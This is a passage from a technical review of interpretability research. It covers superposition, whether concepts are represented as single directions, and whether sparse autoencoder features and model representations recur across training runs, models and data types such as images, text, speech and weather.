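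*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to testing for superposition in time-series models. It found that linear probes for single patterns did worse when a series combined several of them, and it attributes this to interference between concepts in the model. Overlapping features in the toy model similarly cause errors when they are active together. But a steep trend can also make a small shift in level hard to see in the series itself, so the difficulty may lie in the data. Training new probes on the combined series would help distinguish these explanations, since the information might still be in the model in a form that the original probes couldn't detect.

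Some evidence also suggests that these models are not short of capacity. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports that leading transformer models for forecasting have redundant components in their intermediate layers. However, a model could have more layers than it needs while each layer has too few dimensions for its features.

### Small image models

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) write that superposition is nearly impossible to observe directly in networks that classify ordinary photographs. They therefore tried to suppress it and measured how much accuracy fell. They used SoLU, a function that multiplies each activation by its softmax value, which strengthens large activations relative to small ones. For example, activations of 3, 2 and 0 become about 2.1, 0.5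 and 0 before a normalisation step rescales them. If a network depends on many small, overlapping activations, SoLU should reduce its accuracy.

SoLU lowered accuracy on a standard set of small photographs by nearly 50% for networks built like MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by about 1% for a ConvNeXt design. Replacing one type of normalisation with another reduced the drop for the MobileNet design to 17%. All these networks learned from the same images, so architecture affects how much accuracy SoLU takes away.

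It is less clear that the harm measures superposition. SoLU could also harm a network whose features are orthogonal but not aligned with its neurons, because it would suppress the less active neurons that help represent them. Hollard and colleagues also measured how similar different channels' activity patterns were. In MobileNetV3, one of the designs that SoLU harmed most, these patterns were mostly close to orthogonal without SoLU and more similar with it. They interpret this as evidence that the network relies on small amounts of interference, but their measure compares channels rather than features, so it can't show how many features the network stores.

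### Graph networks with known features

A graph network processes items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. It repeatedly combines the activations of each item, or node, with those of its neighbours, then pools all the nodes into one representation of the graph. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained such networks on artificial graphs. Because they had chosen the features, they could measure each feature's direction with probes and class averages, without a sparse autoencoder.

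In one task, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes of up to 16 types, and the network had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. Each type met this condition in about 6% of graphs, so the features were sparse. Pertl and colleagues measured overlap between features on a scale where 0 is the best possible arrangement and 1 is what random directions would give. As they widened the last layer, overlap fell, rose briefly near 16 dimensions, and then fell again. They attribute the rise to newly learned features taking up the extra dimensions at first. In wide layers, the pooled representation came close to the best arrangement, but the individual nodes' representations often had about as much overlap as random directions.

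Some of these networks clearly show superposition. Their last layer had 16 dimensions, enough for all 16 features, but the pooled representations occupied fewer dimensions than the number of features the network had learned, while accuracy remained high. The shortage arose during training. The final ReLU can set a dimension to zero for every graph, and because moving a feature into an unused dimension can raise the loss at first, the dimension tends to stay unused. Pertl and colleagues found that a "leaky" ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, left far fewer dimensions unused. Superposition can therefore depend on how many dimensions the network uses after training, as well as on the layer's width.

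In another task, the graphs contained rings of three, four, five or six nodes, and the network had to detect two particular combinations of them. The layer had 16 dimensions for these four features, but in 44% to 88% of training runs, depending on the architecture, probes for at least one pair of ring sizes pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions. After pooling, this happened in 1% to 45% of runs. Pertl and colleagues call this superposition and say that it is "not merely a symptom of under-capacity". But Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions, a definition that four features in 16 dimensions don't meet.

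The probes may also exaggerate the overlap. Pertl and colleagues accepted any probe that scored at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, so a triangle probe that mostly detected rings of any size might have passed. Probes for different ring sizes would then be nearly parallel because they all detected the same feature.

Some of the overlap probably reflects how the network detects rings. Information travels from node to node, and the short round trips that reveal a triangle also help reveal a square. So the features for triangles tended to align with those for squares, and the features for pentagons with those for hexagons. Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference because the features share dimensions as a result of a real relationship between them. A wider layer would not necessarily remove it, and a method that treated the ring sizes as unrelated directions would discard how they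 are related.

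## Whether concepts are directions in images, sound and physical data as in text

Most interpretability tools treat each concept as one direction in the representation and measure its strength along that direction. But many everyday concepts, such as times of day or colours, have values that are related to one another, and a graph network represents ring sizes in related directions. If the one-direction assumption holds for text but fails for images, sound or weather, the type of data would explain much of the difficulty, whereas the tools are a more likely cause if it fails for text as well.

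*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for the linear representation hypothesis. The dictionary has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, any two directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once. A concept can then vary only in strength.

### A time of day on a circle

Times of day don't fit on a single direction, because 11 pm and 1 am would be far apart. A network can avoid this by arranging the hours in a circle, like a 24-hour clock, which takes two dimensions. If midnight is at (1, 0) and 6 am is at (0, 1), then 3 am is at (0.71, 0.71) and 9 pm is at (0.71, -0.71). 3 am and 9 pm have the same first coordinate, and along any other single direction, other pairs of times have the same value.

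A sparse autoencoder can represent this circle exactly with four units, pointing at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm. It needs units in opposite directions because unit values can't be negative. At 3 am, the midnight and 6 am units both have the value 0.71. Their sum is 1.41, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum. With eight units, one points straight at 3 am and represents it with a value of 1. For N evenly spaced units, the average sum over the whole day is

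tan(π/N) / (π/N)

which is 1.27 for four units, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so the penalty alone favours adding units, although each addition gains less than the one before.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this effect with autoencoders of 4, 8 and 24 units on a circle. Extra units slightly reduce the loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, which the paper calls tiling, and the autoencoder may use units this way instead of representing rarer features. If the circle represented the time of day, an analyst examining the 24 units one by one would find one for about 3 am and another for about 4 am. Each would seem meaningful, but neither would show that the hours form a circle.

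### Mixtures of prototypes in an image model

Fel and colleagues looked for departures from the assumption in DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 units for a 768-dimensional layer, using 1.4 million photographs and 8 active units per token. The dictionary explained over 88% of the variance. To make it more reproducible, they required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

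Three units that encoded a patch's position (on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture) were active across the whole data set. Many directions also overlapped more than random ones would, and some pairs were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Opposite pairs are compatible with the idea of one direction per concept, since the model may use positive and negative values along a single line. The other overlaps are harder to reconcile with that idea. However, some of the overlap may have arisen because the directions were required to be averages of real activations, which tend to resemble one another. Fel and colleagues also suggest that overlap arises because the autoencoder assigns more units to the dimensions along which activations vary most.

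They also examined the activations without a dictionary. The patches of one image formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after they removed information about position. This led them to propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which each token is a sum of mixtures, each drawn from one group of prototypes. A patch might be 70% rabbit and 30% cat among the animal prototypes, and 60% brown and 40% white among the colours. Within each group, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

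The mixtures of two prototypes form a line segment, and the mixtures of three form a triangle. The Minkowski sum of two such shapes is the set of points you get by adding any point in one to any point in the other. For example, a horizontal and a vertical segment of length 1 add up to a square. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a prototype or a region around it, and its strength has a maximum. Once a token has reached the rabbit prototype, pushing it further in the same direction moves it away from anything the model normally represents. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering sometimes stops working when researchers apply it too strongly.

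The theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each attention head in a layer outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The layer adds these outputs together, so the result is always a sum of mixtures. But the hypothesis needs prototypes that stay the same across images, and a head computes new vectors for every image. Language models also use attention, so the argument is not specific to image models. DINOv2's training objective may be a more specific cause, because it compares images with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes.

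Fel and colleagues call their empirical evidence preliminary because other geometries could produce the same patterns. One test compared two kinds of path between tokens. Paths from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to the region where real tokens lie, which is unsurprising because they pass through real tokens. Straight lines soon left that region, which a simple Minkowski sum does not predict. Segments, triangles and other sets of mixtures contain the straight line between any two of their points, and so does any sum of them. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different groups of prototypes, or if real tokens fill only part of the available region.

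Another test reconstructed tokens as mixtures of prototypes, and about ten prototypes per image matched the sparse autoencoder's error. This comparison favours the prototypes, because fitting ten points to one image is easier than fitting one dictionary to every image. The test also covered only the simplest case, a single group of prototypes.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the groups. A square with sides of length 1 is the sum of two segments, but it is also the sum of a square with sides of 0.3 and another with sides of 0.7. As with the rotation of Gaussian factors, no amount of data from the square can show which pair produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to find out how the network built the sum.

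### Thresholds in a weather model

Weather seems a likely place for the one-direction assumption to fail, because atmospheric phenomena often have thresholds and limits. For example, a stationary high-pressure system blocks the usual flow of air only once it is strong enough, and after it has fully developed, higher pressure may not strengthen the block. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, argues that ordinary autoencoders are poorly suited to such behaviour because they apply the same ReLU to every unit. Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, gives each unit its own activation function, a smooth curve with nine control points that are learned along with the autoencoder's other weights.

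Cheon trained both kinds of autoencoder on 3.6 million activation vectors from one layer of SONNY, a small transformer that forecasts the weather. Each vector had 384 dimensions, and each autoencoder had 1,024 units.

| Measure | KAN-SAE | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Units counted as in use | 975 | 566 |
| Median number of days on which a unit was active, out of 53 | 51 | 1 |
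| Average sum of unit values | 111.4 | 147.4 |
| Pairs of units with a correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |

KAN-SAE uses more of its dictionary than the ordinary autoencoder does, and its units duplicate one another less. But the counts of units in use aren't strictly comparable, because Cheon counts a KAN-SAE unit if the control points of its curve are large enough, whether or not the unit was ever active. Cheon also reports the sum of the unit values instead of L0, the number of units active at once. That number may be much higher for KAN-SAE, because a smooth curve needn't be exactly zero over any range. The ordinary autoencoder was also a weak baseline, since almost half its units were unused. Cheon mentions that keeping only the k largest values can reduce this problem, but didn't compare KAN-SAE with an autoencoder that does this.

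The learned curves offer only limited support for the argument about thresholds and limits. Of the 975 curves, 902 bend upwards and 73 bend downwards. An ordinary ReLU unit also bends upwards, and it can express a threshold by staying at zero until its score is high enough. Only the 73 curves that bend downwards have the shape expected of a phenomenon that levels off.

One KAN-SAE unit responded to heatwaves in western Europe and was most active on 27 June 2019, at the peak of a record-breaking heatwave. The closest match in the ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. But both autoencoders had a unit within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, so the learned curves may help much more with some phenomena than with others.

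Cheon then steered the forecast by adding the heatwave unit's direction to the model's activations. Within the range tested, the average temperature over Europe rose almost exactly in proportion to the amount added, by up to 1.42 °C. This direction therefore behaves much as the one-direction assumption predicts. Despite the paper's title, KAN-SAE keeps linear superposition. It still reconstructs activations as a weighted sum of directions and changes only how the encoder calculates the weights.

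Ordinary sparse autoencoders have worked on weather models before. Cheon describes research by MacMillan and Ouellette, who used them to find features for tropical cyclones, sea ice, and daily and seasonal cycles in GraphCast, a larger forecasting model. They could also change the intensity of a predicted hurricane by changing a feature. So a linear tool can sometimes read a model's representations even when the physics in the data is nonlinear.

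### Concepts that have a location

A single number for a concept's strength can also leave out where the concept occurs. A temperature map assigns a value to every location, and a computer stores these values at the points of a grid. Suppose a map has four grid points, and a warm patch can appear at any one of them. An autoencoder that takes the whole map as one vector has to treat (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and the other two positions as unrelated directions, so it needs four units for what a person would call one concept.

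*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) replaces each concept's single strength with a map of strengths. One concept can then represent the warm patch, while its map records where the patch is. The method limits how many concepts are active and how many places each one is active in. Neural operators are networks that turn one function into another. This version describes each concept by its frequencies, so an analyst can evaluate the concept on a finer grid than the one used in training.

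When a handwritten digit moved across an image, an ordinary autoencoder switched to different units, while the neural operator kept a largely stable set of concepts and shifted their maps. Trained on 28-by-28-pixel images, the neural operator could also reconstruct images at higher resolutions, where the ordinary autoencoder's error rose sharply. It matched the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction quality with about a tenth as many concepts. But each of those concepts has a whole map of values, and Tolooshams and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of sparsity aren't equivalent.

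These autoencoders were trained on images rather than on the activations of another network, so the results don't show that networks represent concepts as functions. The advantage might also be smaller for a transformer, because applying an ordinary autoencoder to each image patch separately already gives a map of where each unit is active.

The type of data matters here because the method relies on neighbouring values being related. Tolooshams and colleagues expect it to be less useful for tables and highly irregular data. They made an example of such data by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, which keeps each pixel's values but destroys the spatial structure.

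### Directions in speech

Although sound is continuous, some of its concepts fit the one-direction assumption well. In *[b] = [d]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied self-supervised speech models using recordings from 96 languages. Subtracting the representation of [t] from that of [d] gives a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Adding this direction to the representation of [p] produces [b], and changing how much is added changes the degree of voicing continuously.

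*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) calculates such directions as differences between average representations. This subtraction gives a direction for any property, so finding one proves little. The result for [p] is better evidence because the direction came from a different pair of sounds. The method represents each speech sound by its middle frame because the arithmetic is less reliable with an average of all its frames. The directions may therefore describe the middle of a sound better than its transitions to other sounds.

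These results don't conflict with Aparin and colleagues' finding that many autoencoder units carry traces of a vowel.

### Curved concepts in text

The best-known counterexamples to the assumption that each concept has one direction come from language models, which suggests that text is not the easy case. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to calculate which day or month comes a given number of days or months later, wrapping around after Sunday or December. The paper also reports that the circles represent time continuously.

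*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a circle. It uses 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of confidence in two days, such as a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. These prompts can help distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate directions arranged in order. If the model moves around a circle, its representation of a prompt split between Monday and Thursday should pass near Tuesday and Wednesday. If it averages the two days, the representation should cut across the middle, and its halfway point would be only 22% of the circle's radius from the centre. For Monday and Tuesday the figure would be 90%, so neighbouring days barely distinguish the two possibilities. If the days are separate directions, a dictionary with one unit per day may describe them accurately.

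In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of concepts in the same model, including colours, years and temperatures. A concept manifold is the curve or surface that a concept's representations form as its value changes. They found, for example, that the representations of colours lie on a curved surface on which hue forms a circle. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's outputs changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses these representations, but it doesn't prove that they are curved, since movement between two separate directions could have the same effect.

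Ideally, a small, fixed group of units would represent the whole manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. They first tested for this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best with about four active units per input. With more active units, many redundant units covered overlapping parts of each shape, which they call dilution.

They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active units per token, and found dilution there too. On average, the reconstruction of a concept kept improving as units were added, up to far more units than the concept had dimensions. The dictionary preserved the concept's geometry but spread it across many units. For calendar years, some units responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The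 data probably contributed to this division, because the ten-year cycle comes from how years are written, not from time itself.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered some manifolds afterwards by grouping units by how often they were active together or excluded one another. Comparing the units' directions worked less well, because units that cover different parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. The grouping method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, and attribute the problem to a mismatch between the autoencoder and the geometry.

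### Units that are rarely off

The assumption also requires each concept to be absent most of the time, and this fails in text as well. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied autoencoder units active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the part of the representation that these dense units span and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, almost no dense units appeared. Dense units did appear when they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of less active units. The dense units therefore reflect something in the language model, not just the way the autoencoder was trained.

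Some of these units track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others make next tokens that begin with a particular letter more likely, and one pair affects how uncertain the model's predictions are. Dense units also tend to form opposite pairs, in which the two units represent positive and negative values along one line. DINOv2's dictionary also has opposite pairs and always-active units for position, so these departures are probably not specific to images or text.

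A more serious problem for the assumption is that a direction's meaning may depend on context. One pair of dense units seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked another language model which unit's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may track whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label would be correct. However, Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense units, and they suspect that some are mixtures of sparser features.

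### Whether the data or the tool causes the misfit

Different autoencoders divide the same representation differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type assumes a particular geometry. A ReLU autoencoder works best when a flat boundary separates the inputs that contain a concept from those that don't. An autoencoder that keeps only the k largest values works best when concepts differ in angle and need about the same number of dimensions. Suppose "warm" and "hot" lie along the same direction, at lengths 1 and 3. A ReLU unit with a threshold of 2 can respond to "hot" alone, but a method that separates concepts only by angle can't distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues found corresponding differences for weekdays, which some autoencoders divided by angle and others by straight boundaries.

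Whether the tool fits therefore depends mainly on the shape of the concept, and concepts of different shapes occur within a single type of data. A speech model can represent voicing along one direction, while a language model may need two dimensions for the months. The type of data could still affect how common the problem is, because photographs and weather maps are full of positions and orientations, whereas most sentences don't mention a weekday or a colour. None of these studies measures what share of a model's concepts requires more than one direction, which researchers would need to know to compare data types.

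## Whether the same features recur across runs, models and data types

Two autoencoders of the same kind, trained on the same activations, can divide them into different features. If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network actually uses, a second training run should find them again. Other networks that process the same type of data may also have these features, and so may networks that process other types, if the features reflect the world rather than the signal. If two runs on a single network disagree, a difference between data types can't explain the disagreement.

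### Two runs on the same language model

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Early results suggested the seed made little difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs on a language model as robust to the seed, and other early work found that two runs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their units.

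Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement with larger dictionaries and a newer type of autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest values. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the units one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles), once using the encoder templates and once using the dictionary directions. A unit counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the units were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units.

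Seven more runs on Pythia showed that chance alone did not explain the missing units. If every unit had the same 58% chance of being absent from any other run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so many units seem to be specific to one run or very rare. Some of them are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the unit matched to it in another run responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who trains only one autoencoder will therefore miss some features that a person could understand.

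Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. For each unit in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a unit whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Several units could match the same one, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a unit stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows how the shares of stable and unstable units depend on the autoencoder.

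| Autoencoder | Active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| k largest values | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| k largest values | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| k largest values | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU with learned thresholds | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

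All six rows describe the same layer of the same model, so the choice of autoencoder alone changes the stable share from 50% to 81%. Better reconstruction often goes with lower stability, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the autoencoders in the second and third rows explain nearly the same amount of variance and their stable shares still differ by almost 15 percentage points. These results support the training-and-tools view, at least for this kind of difficulty. Longer training reduces the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

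### Different units in the same plane

Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones, to compensate for unstable units being active less often. Removing the unstable units still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable units often concerned the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable units.

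But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable units are not just noise, since they occupy fewer dimensions than stable units do, and these dimensions are much the same from run to run. The circle of hours shows how units can change between runs while their dimensions stay the same. Suppose one run has three directions in the plane of the circle, pointing at midnight, 8 am and 4 pm, while another has directions pointing at 4 am, noon and 8 pm. Either set can produce any point in the plane by combining positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. But every direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, which gives a cosine of at most 0.5. By the usual rule, the two runs share no features, even though their directions span the same plane.

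Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and autoencoders found them in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and units for these reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This resembles the problem of the rotated Gaussian factors, where the data determine a space but not its axes. It could arise with any type of data, although they caution that it may not explain every unstable unit in a real model.

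Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any units that were stable across runs, yet automatic descriptions of the units could still get high scores. A plausible description is therefore weaker evidence of a real feature than reappearance in other runs.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features an autoencoder finds. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific units, such as ones for Einstein and Turing, in place of one general unit. In feature absorption, a specific unit covers some cases that a general unit should cover. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one unit for words that begin with L and another for the token "lion". If the "lion" unit's direction already includes the first-letter information, the autoencoder can use one fewer active unit by leaving the general one off. The general unit then seems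 to mean "begins with L" but doesn't activate on "lion".

These effects cast doubt on whether there is one correct list of features to find. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that the units are not canonical, because they change with the size of the dictionary and can merge across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose add that a second autoencoder can split the units of the first into more specific ones. They don't think absorption is the main reason runs differ, because longer training makes absorption worse but makes the runs more similar.

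Researchers seem to have measured splitting and absorption only in language models, but neither effect depends on text. A larger dictionary could split a unit for dogs into units for breeds whether it was learned from sentences or pictures. Testing for absorption requires knowing when the general unit should be active, which is simple for the first letter of a word and should also be possible for photographs labeled with both "dog" and the breed.

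### Two runs on an image model

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found instability in image models too in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and other models four times with different seeds, paired the units one to one, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. The average was about 0.5 for DINOv2 with an autoencoder that keeps the k largest values. In one example, the second most important unit for recognising a rabbit had no close counterpart in another run. Its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

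An average cosine of 0.5 doesn't show how many concepts recur, though Fel and colleagues take it to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts remain and the other half are new. With that average, the share of pairs reaching the 0.7 threshold used for the language models could be zero, if every pair had a cosine of 0.5, or as high as 71%, if those pairs had a cosine of exactly 0.7 and the rest 0. We therefore can't tell whether DINOv2's dictionaries are more or less stable than Pythia's, for which the share was 42%.

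The figures for the two language models are not directly comparable either. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder templates to match as well as the dictionary directions, and their dictionaries were twice the size of those for GPT-2. They found that larger dictionaries and more active units both reduce agreement between runs. Image patches often have more active units than words do, so an image dictionary could be less stable for that reason alone. For sound, Aparin and colleagues matched units by when they were active rather than by direction, so their HuBERT results are not directly comparable with the others. Together, these studies establish only that the problem occurs with text, images and sound.

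Fel and colleagues reduced the instability with the constraint from *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which makes each dictionary direction a weighted average of real activations. A slightly relaxed version was much more stable than an ordinary autoencoder and reconstructed activations about as well. But a constraint can make runs agree without finding the directions the network uses. For example, a list of directions chosen in advance would be perfectly stable even if the network used none of them.

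### Different models of the same type of data

Olah and colleagues use the term universality for the idea that similar features form in different networks, as curve detectors do in image models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes later work on "Rosetta Neurons", units that several image models share despite differences in architecture, task and training data. It also mentions a 2015 study in which the early layers of different image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones.

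Finding some shared units is easier than showing that most units are shared. Aparin and colleagues found only a tiny overlap between HuBERT and Whisper, but this probably understates what the two models have in common, because even two autoencoders for the same HuBERT layer have many units that don't match. Units may fail to match across models because of the models or the autoencoders, and a comparison needs repeated autoencoder runs on each model to separate the two.

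### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers compare whole representations instead of individual units, which avoids having to match dictionaries. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become larger and are trained on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, whatever the type of data. If this is right, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text should increasingly represent the same things as similar.

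Their main measure is the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours. Suppose we have six captioned photographs, showing a dog, a wolf, a fox, a cat, a car and a bus, and we compare the two nearest neighbours of each. The dog's neighbours might be the wolf and the fox in an image model, but the wolf and the cat in a language model given the captions. One of the two neighbours matches, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other five items score 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.58. That is only 0.18 above chance, because two unrelated models would average 0.4 when each item's two neighbours come from the five other items. With n items and k neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

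Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, for which the chance level is about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with image models. But they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deeper models have more layers and so more chances of a high score. Wider models also have an advantage on global measures, which compare the distances or similarities between all items at once. When a representation has many dimensions relative to the number of items, even unrelated models get fairly high scores.

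Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the photographs no longer had the right ones, and computing the highest score again. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The correction lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.17 if τ is 0.40, but only to 0.49 if τ is 0.02. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA, a popular global measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that representations converge on which items are close to one another but not on their overall geometry. They found the same pattern for models of video and text.

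*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and also ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links two models share. All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and better models generally shared more.

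This measure may not be very global. The shortest link from any item always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This may be why the new measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old one. The other links connect separate groups of items, but the total score doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from them.

You and colleagues also tested giving shared links less weight if their lengths differ. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 under a mild penalty, 0.39 under a stricter one, and less than 0.0001 under the strictest. The scores fell to about 84%, 37% and 6% of their original values, respectively. Such penalties inevitably lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the advantage of better models shrank as the penalty grew. The models seem to converge more on which items belong together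 than on how far apart they are.

### Broad categories and fine detail

Both groups tested image and language models on the same 1,024 pairs as the original study. Koepke and colleagues argue that such a small collection can reveal only coarse agreement. If it contains only a few cars, both models will choose another car as a car's neighbour because nothing else is closer. In a much larger collection, they may make sensible but different choices, with the image model picking a car photographed from the same angle and the language model picking a caption about the same make of car.

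To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared ten neighbours per item, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only one. These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for 15 million items. But pairs of models for the same type of data, such as DINOv2 and the image encoder of CLIP, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours instead grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, the overlap between images and text hardly changed. Image and language models therefore agree about broad categories but much less about fine detail.

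The comparison between DINOv2 and CLIP is particularly relevant to the data-specific view. These models have different objectives, but they agree with each other far more than DINOv2 agrees with a language model. This may be because both receive the same photograph, while a caption leaves out most of what is in it. Koepke and colleagues therefore wrote much longer captions with the help of another model. Agreement between images and text improved, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between image models.

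They conclude that images and text lead models to organise fine detail differently. One of their results doesn't fit this neatly. They correlated the distances between items in two models and expressed the result as a share of the agreement between image models. Agreement between images and text was 77% to 85% of that level within a single category, such as one kind of dog, but only 51% to 58% across all the items. If the disagreement were mainly about fine detail, we might expect the opposite. However, the two percentages have different baselines, since image models may also agree less with one another within a category. Some of the image models, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, are also closely related, which could make the baseline unusually high.

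Koepke and colleagues found a similar decline for text and sound, and for text and video, in collections of up to 100,000 items. Better language models agreed slightly more with a video model but no more with a sound model. The researchers suggest that the captions for the sounds may have been too short to show an improvement. Their study is one of the few comparisons to include data other than text and images, but it used only one sound model.

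How much two models agree also depends on the image. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026, *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*) rotated the representations of four image models to fit one another as closely as possible, then ranked the 1,024 Wikipedia images by how much the models still disagreed about each. Image and language models agreed up to twice as much on the images the four models disagreed about least as on a random selection. Hosseini and colleagues haven't yet identified what these images have in common. Until someone does, an average score for images against text will reflect the choice of images as much as the two types of data.

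### How superposition affects the scores

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that two networks represent different things. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that common global measures depend on how a network packs its features together as well as on which features it has. Suppose that two networks store the same n features in fewer dimensions. For each network, we can make a table G of the overlaps between all pairs of feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, linear CKA is approximately

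(sum of G_a × G_b) / √(sum of G_a² × sum of G_b²),

where each sum runs over all the entries in the tables.

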